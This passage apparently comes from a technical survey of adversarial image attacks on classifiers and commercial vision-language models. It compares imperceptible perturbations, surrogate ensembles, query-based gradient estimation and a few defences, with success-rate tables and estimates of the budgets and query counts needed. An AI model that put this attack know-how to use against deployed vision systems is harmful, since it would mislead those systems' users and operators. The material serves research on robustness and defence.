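Dai and colleagues made the momentum attack less visible by penalising saturation, and the same penalty works with other attacks. It grows with the largest change to any pixel value, and the attacker subtracts it from the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;J(x+\delta)-\lambda\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The attack keeps a list of corrections v, with one entry per pixel value. If u is the direction that the original attack would take, each step with the default settings is

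$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t+\alpha(u_t-v_t)\big),\qquad v_{t+1}=\Pi_1\big(v_t+\beta(2\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)\big)$$

A pixel value that has moved far upwards builds up a positive correction, which then pulls it back down. The projection Π₁ keeps the sum of the corrections' sizes at or below λ. When the sum exceeds λ, Π₁ shrinks every correction by the same amount, and corrections smaller than that amount become zero. The remaining corrections act mostly on the pixel values that have moved furthest. Because the method does not change u, an attacker can add the method to many attacks with little extra computation.

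The table shows five of the seven attacks that Dai and colleagues tested at ε = 16. The figures in the third column are corrected for the surrogate.

| Attack | Average success, with surrogate | Estimated success, unseen models | LPIPS | LPIPS with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 22% | 0.155 | 0.128 |
| Momentum | 42.9% | 35% | 0.289 | 0.198 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 51% | 0.296 | 0.220 |
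| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 78% | 0.214 | 0.199 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 96% | 0.293 | 0.257 |

On average across the seven attacks, the penalty lowers LPIPS by 17% and NIQE by 14%. Six of the attacks also become slightly more successful, while the seventh, OPS, loses less than half a percentage point.

The penalty helps less than these averages suggest when the attacker already uses a strong method. For MDCSMEF, it lowers LPIPS by only 7%, and the attack needs ε = 6 to reach 50% average success with or without it. For the momentum attack, the penalty reduces the required ε from 22 to 20. Switching from the momentum attack to MDCSMEF reduces it far more, from 22 to 6.

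Dai and colleagues also chose the penalty strength separately for each attack, using the same 1,000 images on which they report results. This probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new images. With a transformer as the surrogate, LPIPS improved by only 7% on average across three attacks.

### Visibility priors and diffusion models

Some attacks use prior knowledge of where or how people are likely to notice changes. PS Attack computes a map of just noticeable differences in advance and allows larger changes where people should be less sensitive. CAME places the perturbation using maps of the regions that matter most to several classifiers. TESSER smooths the perturbation to reduce fine noise.

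Dai and colleagues compared these with their own penalised attacks at an average success rate of about 63%, using a transformer as the surrogate. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

| Attack | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with penalty | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with penalty | 0.042 | 4.83 |

Starting from a strong attack worked better than building knowledge about visibility into the attack. OPS probably does so well because it reaches 63% at a much smaller budget than the others. The two metrics may underrate PS Attack, since neither was designed to measure just noticeable differences, and the study had no human viewers.

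Other methods use diffusion models to hide the changes in a natural-looking picture. DiffAttack alters the diffusion model's internal representation of the image instead of its pixels. Dai and colleagues estimate that it takes about ten times as long as an ordinary attack, but they did not include diffusion methods in their comparison. Wang and colleagues tested DiffAttack on classifiers and concluded that its emphasis on invisibility reduces transfer.

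AdvDiffVLM applies the approach to vision-language models and places its changes in parts of the picture that seem visually unimportant. In Li and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on at most 2% of images against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Its images differed from the originals by about 24 levels on average (root mean square), compared with 9 for M-Attack. PSI also uses a diffusion model, so using one doesn't rule out success.

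### How much of the gain survives at ε = 4?

Comparing M-Attack with M-Attack-V2 gives the clearest evidence. The table shows the percentage-point difference in their success rates at each budget.

| Victim model | Gain at ε = 4 | Gain at ε = 8 | Gain at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 | 21 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12 | 33 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 37 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 22 | 6 |
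| Grok 4.7 | 33 | 23 | 5 |

On the three GPT-6 models, M-Attack-V2's gain over M-Attack at ε = 4 is between a third and a half of its gain at ε = 16. On the two easier victim models, the gain is larger at ε = 4, because both attacks succeed almost every time at ε = 16. M-Attack-V2 succeeds 2.2 to 3.3 times as often as M-Attack at ε = 4, and 1.05 to 2.4 times as often at ε = 16. The first-order calculation predicts this pattern for a better-aligned perturbation. But the two attacks also use different surrogates, so the gain doesn't come only from how they compute the perturbation.

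At ε = 4, SSA-CWA mostly loses its advantage over AttackVLM, which matches whole images on one surrogate. SSA-CWA succeeds on 1 to 5% of images against these five models, and AttackVLM on 0 to 2%.

Zhao and colleagues tested the components of M-Attack-V2 separately only at ε = 16, so their paper doesn't show which ones still help at ε = 4. Momentum should help less at ε = 4, because a smaller budget keeps the steps closer together and their gradients should differ less. Cropping moves the patch grid just as much at any budget, so averaging over crops should keep more of its benefit. An ablation at ε = 4 could test both predictions, but it would need many more than 100 images to detect differences between such low success rates.

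For classifiers, Wang and colleagues tested only ε = 16. Dai and colleagues went down to ε = 2, but they plotted the results at the smallest budgets without giving the success rates. In their comparison at 50%, the momentum attack needed 3.7 times the budget of MDCSMEF. If that ratio holds, MDCSMEF at ε = 4 would do about as well as the momentum attack at ε = 15. The unseen classifiers would then mislabel roughly a third of images, including a few they would have mislabelled without the attack. This rough estimate depends on a single comparison and applies only to untargeted attacks on undefended classifiers. If it is right, imperceptible transfer is already much more practical on those classifiers than on the GPT-6 models.

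## How much do more surrogate models, or closer ones, help?

An ensemble attack computes one perturbation on several surrogates, usually by averaging their losses or gradients. M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 both use a handful of CLIP encoders this way. An attacker can improve an ensemble by adding surrogates or by choosing ones more like the victim. Adding surrogates helps only up to a limit, which depends on how closely the surrogates resemble the victim and one another.

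### The ceiling on a large ensemble

Scale the gradients of T surrogates to length 1. Suppose the cosine between any two surrogates is r, and the cosine between each surrogate and an unseen victim is v. When the attacker adds the gradients, the components that point the victim's way add up to Tv. The components specific to each surrogate point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so the sum has a length of only √(T + T(T−1)r). Dividing the first by the second gives the ensemble's cosine with the victim:

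$$\cos = \frac{v\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{1+(T-1)\,r}}\;<\;\frac{v}{\sqrt{r}}$$

If the surrogates had nothing in common, the cosine would grow with the square root of their number. If they resemble one another at all, it levels off at v/√r. This limit holds when the surrogates' similarity to one another, r, is greater than v², as it almost always is. Adding surrogates brings the cosine closer to the limit, while using surrogates closer to the victim raises the limit by raising v.

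The table applies the formula to the earlier worked example, where a white-box attack needs ε = 0.5 and a single surrogate with an alignment of 0.05 needs ε = 10. It treats the cosine as the gradient alignment.

| Surrogates | Alignment, r = 0.05 | ε needed | Alignment, r = 0.3 | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 5.4 | 0.07 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 5.9 |
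| 64 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.09 | 5.6 |
| No limit | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 5.5 |

Nine surrogates are enough to bring the budget below 4 if they differ from one another as much as they differ from the victim. At r = 0.3, no number of surrogates is enough, and 64 help about as much as three unrelated ones.

### From 1 to 64 classifiers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, varied the number of surrogates over a much wider range than earlier work. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who compared ImageNet gradients in 2016.) They collected 64 ImageNet classifiers, drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64, and attacked seven other classifiers. The attacks were targeted at ε = 8, with 100 photographs and five chosen labels: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. The success rates roughly followed

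$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Under this relation, each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from one to two, but requires adding 32 models instead of one. The slope α depends on the victim's architecture, and C also depends on the chosen label and the attack's settings.

The fit is decent but not tight. Its mean squared errors, between 0.0023 and 0.0040, correspond to typical misses of 5 or 6 percentage points. A curve that slowly flattens could probably fit the same points about as well, and the straight line must eventually fail because a success rate can't exceed 100%. With only a few surrogates, the results also varied a lot depending on which models were randomly drawn.

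Defended classifiers showed the same trend, even though none of the surrogates had a defence. Using the full ensemble improved attack success by more than 20% on adversarially trained models, more than 30% on DiffPure, and more than 70% on the denoiser that won the 2017 contest.

The attack method affects how much an ensemble helps. Liu and colleagues found that with the ordinary momentum method, the averaged gradient shrinks towards zero as the ensemble grows, because the surrogates' gradients point in conflicting directions. Momentum attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small average alone wouldn't stop them. More likely, the signs become unreliable once most of the gradient has cancelled. The momentum attack still improved with more surrogates, but more slowly than methods such as CWA, so Liu and colleagues used SSA-CWA in their main experiments.

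The paper also offers a theorem as motivation. If the surrogates are independent draws from the same population as the victim, the gap in average loss between the perturbation found and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T. Liu and colleagues concede that their models aren't independent draws, since nearly all were trained on ImageNet, and they treat the theorem as a sign of convergence rather than an explanation of the fitted line. The proof also assumes that the loss is flat at the best perturbation, but a tight perturbation budget usually stops the attacker while the loss is still changing.

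### Does the relation hold at small budgets?

Adding surrogate models helps untargeted attacks on classifiers even when the perturbation is very small. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment at ε = 2, well below the working threshold for imperceptibility, and success against three victim models again rose in line with log T, where T is the number of surrogates. They chose this small budget because, at larger ones, untargeted attacks reach 100% success too easily to show a trend.

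That remark matters more for imperceptible attacks than the fitted line does, because it implies that a large enough ensemble can make ordinary classifiers mislabel nearly every image with changes that people probably can't see. However, the victim models had no defenses and were trained on the same photographs as most of the surrogates. The success rate also includes every wrong label, even any the victim would have given without an attack.

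The smallest budget the paper tests for targeted attacks is ε = 8, and we have no good reason to assume that the slope measured there also applies at ε = 4. If a budget is too small for even a well-aligned perturbation to reach the chosen label, doubling the ensemble will add almost nothing until alignment passes some minimum.

### Twelve encoders against commercial models

Liu and colleagues then replaced the classifiers with 12 CLIP-type encoders and attacked commercial vision-language models. They report that success still rose with the number of surrogates. The figures below are averages over the five objects for the full ensemble. An attack counts as a success if the victim model's description mentions the chosen object.

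| Victim model | 12 encoders, ε = 8 | 12 encoders, ε = 16 | M-Attack, ε = 8 | M-Attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 82% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 | 38% | 73% | 5% | 29% |

The large ensemble does far better than M-Attack on Claude 3.5 but worse on GPT-4o. The comparison is loose because the two studies set different goals and count success differently. Changing only the object moved the success rate on GPT-4o at ε = 16 from 52% for a car to 99% for a cat. Liu and colleagues also used a stricter count that rejects any answer mentioning noise or poor image quality, which lowered success by about 10% at ε = 8.

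The 12 encoders are also similar to one another, so they help less than 12 unrelated surrogates would. Eleven are vision transformers, seven use patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and seven were trained on the same collection of captioned images, LAION-2B. If, for illustration, the typical cosine between their gradients were 0.3, the 12 would help about as much as 2.8 unrelated surrogates.

With more surrogates, the chosen object also became easier to make out in amplified images of the perturbation. One would expect this if averaging keeps the features that models share. The clearer object may also make the perturbation easier for people to notice, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

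### What the theory of ensembles adds

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind PSI, give a more formal account in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They imagine a population of models that the victim might come from. They define a perturbation's transferability error, which an attacker wants to be zero, as the average loss that the best possible perturbation would cause across that population minus the average loss that this one causes.

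For a squared loss, the average loss splits into two parts. If f is a model's output on the perturbed image, f̄ is the average output over the population and y is the correct label, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(f)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose surrogates that are strong and diverse, while warning that they can't maximise both at once.

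The diversity term can raise the average loss without fooling more models. Suppose the correct label is +1, any negative output is an error, and the loss is squared error. One perturbation makes two models both output −1, which fools both and gives an average loss of 4. Another makes them output −3 and +1, which fools only one. Its average loss is 8 because the outputs vary more, so the paper's definition counts it as transferring better.

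Yao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the transferability error. The limit has two parts: one measures how flexible the surrogates are, and the other measures how much they depend on one another. For a given degree of dependence, the limit falls in proportion to 1/√N as the number of surrogates N grows. It falls faster if the surrogates are simpler or less dependent.

The limit is too loose to serve as a guarantee for any ensemble described here. Even with fully independent surrogates and the flexibility term set to zero, a 95% guarantee exceeds the largest possible error until N reaches about 92. The limit is useful for seeing whether each factor raises or lowers it.

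Yao and colleagues tested the theory on 54 small networks, trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They varied the architecture, the training images and the strength of regularisation. They then attacked a ResNet-18 with up to 18 surrogates at a time, and adding surrogates consistently raised the success rate. The diversity term contributed very little, because it was around ten times smaller than the loss in some tests and a hundred times smaller in others.

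Diverse surrogates may still help. Yao and colleagues measure how much the models' outputs differ on one perturbed image, but the ceiling calculation depends on how much their gradients differ. Two models can give the same wrong answer and still have nearly perpendicular gradients.

### Two close surrogates can beat two distant ones

Zhao and colleagues varied the set of surrogate models in M-Attack-V2 and kept its other settings fixed. The table shows attack success at ε = 16, as rated by the judge. DINOv2 is an open encoder trained on images without captions.

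| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2, patch size 14 | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP, patch size 14 | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP, patch size 16 | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP, patch size 32 | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Four CLIP, patch sizes 14, 16, 32 and 32 | 99% | 67% | 97% |

All four surrogate pairs are the same size, but the pair that works best on Claude 3.7 works worst on the other two victim models. Someone who tested only the patch-14 pair would conclude that Claude 3.7 resists transfer attacks almost completely.

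Adding two more surrogates to the patch-32 pair raised attack success on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, but not consistently on Claude 3.7. Zhao and colleagues tested six ensembles of four models, all containing that pair. Compared with the pair alone, success rose from 79% to between 97 and 99% on GPT-4o, and from 59% to at least 90% on Gemini 2.5. On Claude 3.7, the pair alone reached 70%, while the larger ensembles ranged from 59 to 73%.

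Claude 3.7's encoder may also use large patches, but patch size doesn't fully explain transfer even between open encoders. Zhao and colleagues computed perturbations on one encoder at a time and scored how well they transferred to others, using 1,000 images. Perturbations from each patch-32 CLIP encoder transferred better to the other (0.49 and 0.58) than to patch-14 encoders (0.28 and 0.31 on average). But perturbations from the two patch-14 CLIP encoders scored higher on patch-16 encoders than on other patch-14 ones, partly because the patch-14 group included three DINOv2 models. Training therefore probably matters as well.

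Adding surrogates that don't resemble the victim may reduce an ensemble's success more at small budgets. According to *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), earlier ensemble attacks typically gave every surrogate equal weight. Suppose two surrogates are equally well aligned with the victim, two others aren't aligned at all, and all four gradients are perpendicular. Adding the second pair then lowers the ensemble's alignment by 29%. Success on Claude 3.7 barely fell at ε = 16, possibly because the budget was larger than the attack needed, but the same loss of alignment could reduce success much more at ε = 4. An attacker who knew which surrogates resembled the victim would do better to leave the others out.

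### Adding other kinds of encoder

Zhao and colleagues also added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model, to the four CLIP encoders. They used this larger set to attack the GPT-6 models, again at ε = 16.

| Attack and surrogates | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, four CLIP encoders | 60% | 61% | 76% |
| M-Attack-V2, the same four plus DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B | 73% | 75% | 83% |
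| M-Attack-V2, three CLIP encoders plus DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B | 74% | 62% | 81% |
| MPCAttack, same surrogates as the row above | 48% | 38% | 49% |

The two additions raised success by 7 to 14 percentage points. These gains are less certain than they look, because M-Attack-V2 scored 69% on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in another experiment with the four CLIP encoders. Compared with that score, the gains are 4 and 6 points, respectively. The 7-point gain on GPT-6 Luna is smaller than the spread between repeated experiments on that model. The rate of matching at least one keyword also rose, from 69% to 82% on GPT-6 Astra and from 70% to 82% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

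Since the two models were added at the same time, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. In the last two rows, which use identical surrogates, M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points, so on these victims, how the perturbation was computed made a bigger difference than the two extra models.

Zhao and colleagues selected their four CLIP encoders partly by testing ensembles on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. An attacker with no access to those three models couldn't have selected encoders this way. The later results on the GPT-6 models don't have this problem, because the selection didn't use them.

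### Why a little robustness might help

Attackers can also change how they train the surrogate. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) proposes using robust features for targeted transfer attacks, which means training the surrogate to withstand small perturbations. This training may help the attacker fool the victim by removing quirks that make the surrogate's gradient misleading, even though it makes the surrogate itself harder to fool.

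A later paper, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), connects transfer to the smoothness of the surrogate and the similarity of its gradients to the victim's. Improving one can worsen the other. Light adversarial training should mostly remove the most fragile non-robust features. If many of those are specific to one model, the surrogate's gradient will become smoother and better aligned with those of other models. Heavier training also removes fragile features that ordinary models share, so attacks built on the surrogate no longer exploit weaknesses the victim still has.

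A made-up example shows how this could produce a peak. Suppose each model's gradient has three perpendicular parts, which come from features only that model uses, fragile features that ordinary models share, and robust features that all models share. In that order, the parts have lengths 9.5, 3 and 1 for an ordinary victim, and 1, 0 and 1 for an adversarially trained victim.

| Surrogate | Own features | Shared fragile features | Robust features | Cosine with ordinary victim | Cosine with adversarially trained victim |
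|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Slightly robust | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Strongly robust | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The slightly robust surrogate is best against the ordinary victim, with more than twice the alignment of either other surrogate. The strongly robust surrogate is best against the adversarially trained victim. So the best amount of robustness depends on whether the victim was adversarially trained, which the attacker may not know.

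The example assumes that light adversarial training removes features specific to one model before those it shares with other models. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred better from simpler surrogates, which offers some indirect support, though those surrogates were not adversarially trained.

Strongly robust surrogates have another drawback for imperceptible attacks. Their gradients point towards features that small changes barely affect, so a perturbation that follows these gradients may have to be large to work, even when its direction is right.

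### Can an operator measure similarity in advance?

If similarity affects transfer this much, a company might estimate its exposure by measuring how closely its model resembles open models. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes measuring this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The method runs the same images through two networks and records how similar each network's internal responses are for every pair of images. CKA then compares the two sets of similarities and gives a score from 0 to 1.

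Cox and Bunzel recommend testing a model before release with at least one surrogate whose similarity score with it is 0.55 or more and at least one whose score is 0.35 or less. Preferably, there would be five or more surrogates in total. The close surrogates should reveal the most likely attacks, and the distant ones should cover weaknesses that the close ones miss. They would then use a regression to estimate risk from the results. The paper reports no experiments of its own.

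In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) compared a large set of convolutional networks. The networks' similarity scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A decision tree using these scores predicted with over 90% accuracy whether some kinds of transferred attack would succeed. But the results varied across subsets of the data, and Klause and Bunzel say more research is needed before generalising them.

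The suggested thresholds are also hard to meet. Both are two standard deviations from the average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, only about 2% of pairs would pass each one. For vision transformers, the thresholds might need to be quite different.

A more basic problem is that CKA compares responses to images, while transfer depends on how the loss reacts to small changes in them. Two networks could respond similarly to ordinary photographs and still have very different gradients, just as overlapping crops of one picture can have very different gradients on a single encoder. CKA also doesn't depend on ε, so one score can't show whether an attack will work at ε = 4 as well as at ε = 16.

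Cox and Bunzel argue that the test surrogates should be varied, partly on the grounds that models share about 25 adversarial directions. That number is Tramèr and colleagues' figure for fully connected networks. If the overlap is usually as small as Tramèr and colleagues found between convolutional networks, a handful of surrogates could miss most of a model's weaknesses.

The method needs the victim's internal responses, which only its owner has. But an owner who can compute CKA can normally compute gradients too, and so could directly measure gradient alignment with each open encoder. CKA may still be useful for screening a long list of surrogates. For the final estimate, running the attacks from the closest candidates at several budgets would be more convincing than any similarity score.

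### The missing encoders and budgets

No open encoder is known to resemble those in the GPT-6 models. The ensemble of six surrogates still fails on about a quarter of images for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at ε = 16, and adding more CLIP encoders with similar training may not help much. An encoder trained jointly with a language model, on different data and with a different way of dividing up the image, might help more than another dozen CLIP models. InternVL3-1B's possible contribution is a reason to try this, but a test would have to add it without DINOv2 to isolate its effect.

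Scaling data are also missing for attacks on commercial models at the small values of ε needed for imperceptibility. Liu and colleagues' targeted tests go no lower than ε = 8, and Zhao and colleagues varied the surrogates only at ε = 16. A useful experiment would run targeted attacks at ε = 2 and 4 with ensembles of, say, 1, 4, 12 and 48 encoders, and report how similar the encoders' gradients are. It would need far more than the usual 100 images, because at success rates near 13%, the difference between two ensembles' success rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points when each is tested on a separate set of 100 images. With 1,000 images each, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points.

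## Can queries to the victim model make up for a poor surrogate?

An attacker who has no open encoder close to GPT-6 Astra's can still learn about the victim model from its answers to queries. With enough answers, the attacker can correct a surrogate that gives the wrong direction for the perturbation. The number of queries needed depends on what the victim returns and how small the perturbation has to be.

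### What one answer reveals

Many classifiers return a score for every label, so an attacker can track the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes these attacks as lowering the margin until it turns negative, when the correct label no longer has the highest score. If a change to the input lowers the margin from 0.62 to 0.61, the attacker learns which direction to go in, even though the predicted label hasn't changed.

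Some attacks use the scores to estimate a gradient. Others use random search, trying random changes one at a time and keeping only those that reduce the margin. Square Attack, a common benchmark, does this with square patches of noise.

If the victim returns only a label, most small changes reveal almost nothing because the label stays the same. The attacker has to work close to the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change can flip the answer. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. *ADBA* (2024) reports a label-only attack that fooled six ImageNet classifiers about 90% of the time within 1,000 queries, and over 99% within 10,000. The attack could change each pixel value by up to ε = 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 13 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

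A free-text answer can contain more information than a label, but it doesn't give the attacker a number to optimize. The attacker would have to create one, for example by scoring how closely the answer matches the target image.

### Estimating a gradient in 150,528 dimensions

The obvious way to estimate a gradient is to adjust one pixel value at a time and measure the change in loss. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each one in both directions takes about 300,000 queries per gradient.

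Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, start from a cheaper method, the random gradient-free estimator (RGF). It moves the whole image a short distance σ in a random direction u of length 1 and records the change in the victim's loss J. After q such probes, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{J(x+\sigma u_i)-J(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

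Directions that raise the loss a lot get a large positive weight, and directions that lower it get a negative one. For an image with D values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{D+q-1}}$$

With 50 probes, this is only 0.018. But the probes' errors are random, so they cancel out as the attacker adds more probes. A surrogate's errors tend to repeat no matter how often the attacker uses it.

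In the earlier worked example, a white-box attack needs ε = 0.5, so an attack at budget ε needs an alignment of 0.5/ε. The table uses the cosine as the alignment and assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the attack.

| Budget | Alignment needed | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 8 | 0.0625 | 590 |
| ε = 4 | 0.125 | 2,400 |
| ε = 2 | 0.25 | 10,000 |
| ε = 1 | 0.5 | 50,000 |

Halving the budget roughly quadruples the number of queries. A targeted attack needs far more queries. With the white-box budget of 2.5 from the earlier example, it needs an alignment of 0.625 at ε = 4, which takes about 96,000 queries.

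The same formula converts a surrogate's cosine into an equivalent number of queries. A cosine of 0.03, typical of the ImageNet classifiers that Liu and colleagues compared in 2016, is equivalent to about 140 queries, and a cosine of 0.2 to about 6,300. By this measure, an attacker can replace a poor surrogate with relatively few queries but needs thousands to replace a good one.

### The surrogate's gradient as a head start

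Cheng and colleagues combine both sources of information. Their method, P-RGF, draws its probes partly from the surrogate's gradient direction v and partly at random:

$$u_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\;v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\;r_i$$

Here r_i is a random direction perpendicular to v. The weight λ depends on how well the surrogate's gradient matches the victim's. An attacker who can see the victim's scores can estimate this match without access to the victim's weights. One probe along v shows how steeply the victim's loss rises in that direction, and ten random probes give the overall size of its gradient.

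The paper derives the best λ, which sets how much the attack relies on the surrogate's gradient. With 50 probes per step and 150,528 input values, the attack should use the surrogate's gradient alone if its cosine similarity to the victim's gradient is above about 0.026, and ignore it below about 0.0026. In between, the attack should combine the surrogate's gradient with random probes.

In the L∞ tests, Cheng and colleagues used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, set ε to 0.05 and allowed at most 10,000 queries per image. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and the average number of queries for successful attacks.

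| Method | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random probes | 94.4%, 1,565 | 98.8%, 1,064 | 99.4%, 990 |
| Random probes plus surrogate | 93.8%, 979 | 98.5%, 635 | 99.0%, 507 |
| Coarse random probes | 97.2%, 1,034 | 100%, 502 | 99.7%, 595 |
| Coarse random probes plus surrogate | 97.3%, 812 | 99.7%, 370 | 99.6%, 388 |

The surrogate cuts queries by a fifth to a half but barely changes the success rate. Random probes would have succeeded anyway, given enough queries. Cheng and colleagues also found that the surrogate's gradient helps most at the start of an attack and less later, when the attack has probably exploited most of what the surrogate and the victim have in common.

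Coarse probes change whole blocks of pixels together, which reduces the search to 50 by 50 blocks in three colour channels, or 7,500 values. This may make the perturbation easier to see, because blocks four or five pixels wide produce a coarse mottled pattern. Square Attack's patches have the same drawback.

An appendix to the paper tests a simpler method: averaging the surrogate's gradient with the estimate from random probes. This needs about as few queries as biased sampling. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) develops both methods further. Later attacks use more than the surrogate's gradient. For example, CGAttack, described in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), learns which perturbations tend to work on surrogates, then uses queries to adapt part of what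 it learned to the victim.

### Defences against queries

Defended classifiers are much harder to attack with queries. When Cheng and colleagues put JPEG compression in front of Inception-v3, the success rate of random probes fell from 94% to 27%. Adding the surrogate raised it to 45%, and using coarse probes as well raised it to 64%. Against a defence that randomly alters the input, the three rates were 13%, 42% and 67%. The surrogate helps far more here than on undefended models, perhaps because these defences distort the victim's outputs but don't affect the surrogate's gradient.

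Other defences alter the scores. Adding random noise to them slows the attacker, but Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, point out that an attacker can send more queries and average the noise away. Their defence shifts the scores slightly, without randomness, so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one while the top label stays the same. They report lower success rates for four query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. But since the defence never changes the top label, it should have no effect on attacks that use only labels.

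### Queries and transfer at the same small budget

Most of these results use perturbation budgets well above the threshold for imperceptibility. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) uses ε = 0.05 in its ImageNet tests, as Cheng and colleagues did seven years earlier.

At perturbation sizes of ε ≈ 13 to 16, queries easily beat the older transfer attacks. Random probes fooled Inception-v3 on 94% of images at ε ≈ 13, while the momentum attack had a 37% success rate at ε = 16 in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The strongest recent transfer attacks have largely closed this gap. OPS averages 96.5% on unseen classifiers at ε = 16 without any queries.

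These figures allow only a guess at how many queries an attack would need at ε = 4. If the number of queries quadruples each time the perturbation limit halves, the 990 queries for ResNet-50 at ε ≈ 13 become about 10,000 at ε = 4, and the 1,565 for Inception-v3 become about 16,000. An attack with the usual cap of 10,000 queries would then fail on many images for which it could succeed with more. *GSBA^K* (2025) reports that the advantage of its score-based attack over an older method grows when the perturbation limit is smaller or the attacker has more queries, but that every black-box method does poorly with few queries.

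*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks, including transfer and query attacks, on ImageNet classifiers at ε = 4 and counted how often the victim's label changed. LGV, a transfer attack, succeeded 87% of the time on an ordinary classifier but only 2% of the time on an adversarially trained one from 2020. So untargeted transfer at ε = 4 can work very well on an undefended victim, at least with a suitable surrogate.

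Their results for BASES bear more directly on whether queries can make up for a poor surrogate. BASES, the method from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, uses the victim's outputs to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. Against the most robust victims, it succeeded 1.3% of the time with ordinary surrogates and 12.6% with adversarially trained ones. Reweighting the ordinary surrogates therefore could not make up for the lack of better ones. BASES searches only among mixtures of its surrogates, so if none of them gives a useful attack direction, more queries won't help much. P-RGF can search in any direction, but it needs many more queries.

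The attacker's lack of information may not fully explain these low rates. Adversarial training removes many small adversarial perturbations altogether, so for some images there may have been none to find. But if a query attack fooled a commercial model on most images at ε = 4, that would show that small adversarial perturbations exist for those images, and that transfer attacks fail because the attacker lacks the information to find them. Outsiders can't run a white-box attack on a commercial model, so queries are their only direct way to check whether such perturbations exist.

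### Contract And Conquer

An attacker can also use queries to build a better surrogate. Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained a surrogate to copy the victim in general. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) trains one to copy the victim only around the image being attacked.

The attacker first queries the victim for the labels of 300 images, the original and the 299 nearest to it in a random sample of 10,000. The attacker then trains a small surrogate network, ResNet-18, on these labels and attacks it with the momentum method. If the victim gives the perturbed image the same wrong label as the surrogate, the attack has succeeded. If it doesn't, the attacker adds the image and the victim's label to the training set, retrains the surrogate, and searches a smaller region around the failed image. Each region's radius is 99% of the distance between the last two attempts.

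The paper proves that this process must succeed within a fixed number of rounds, under certain assumptions. As the regions shrink, two successive attempts eventually lie so close together that the surrogate has to give both the same label. The later one fools the surrogate, so that label is wrong. But the surrogate has already learned the victim's own label for the earlier attempt, which means that the victim must have mislabelled it too. The number of rounds n needed satisfies

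$$n-1\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(\delta\gamma/\kappa)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

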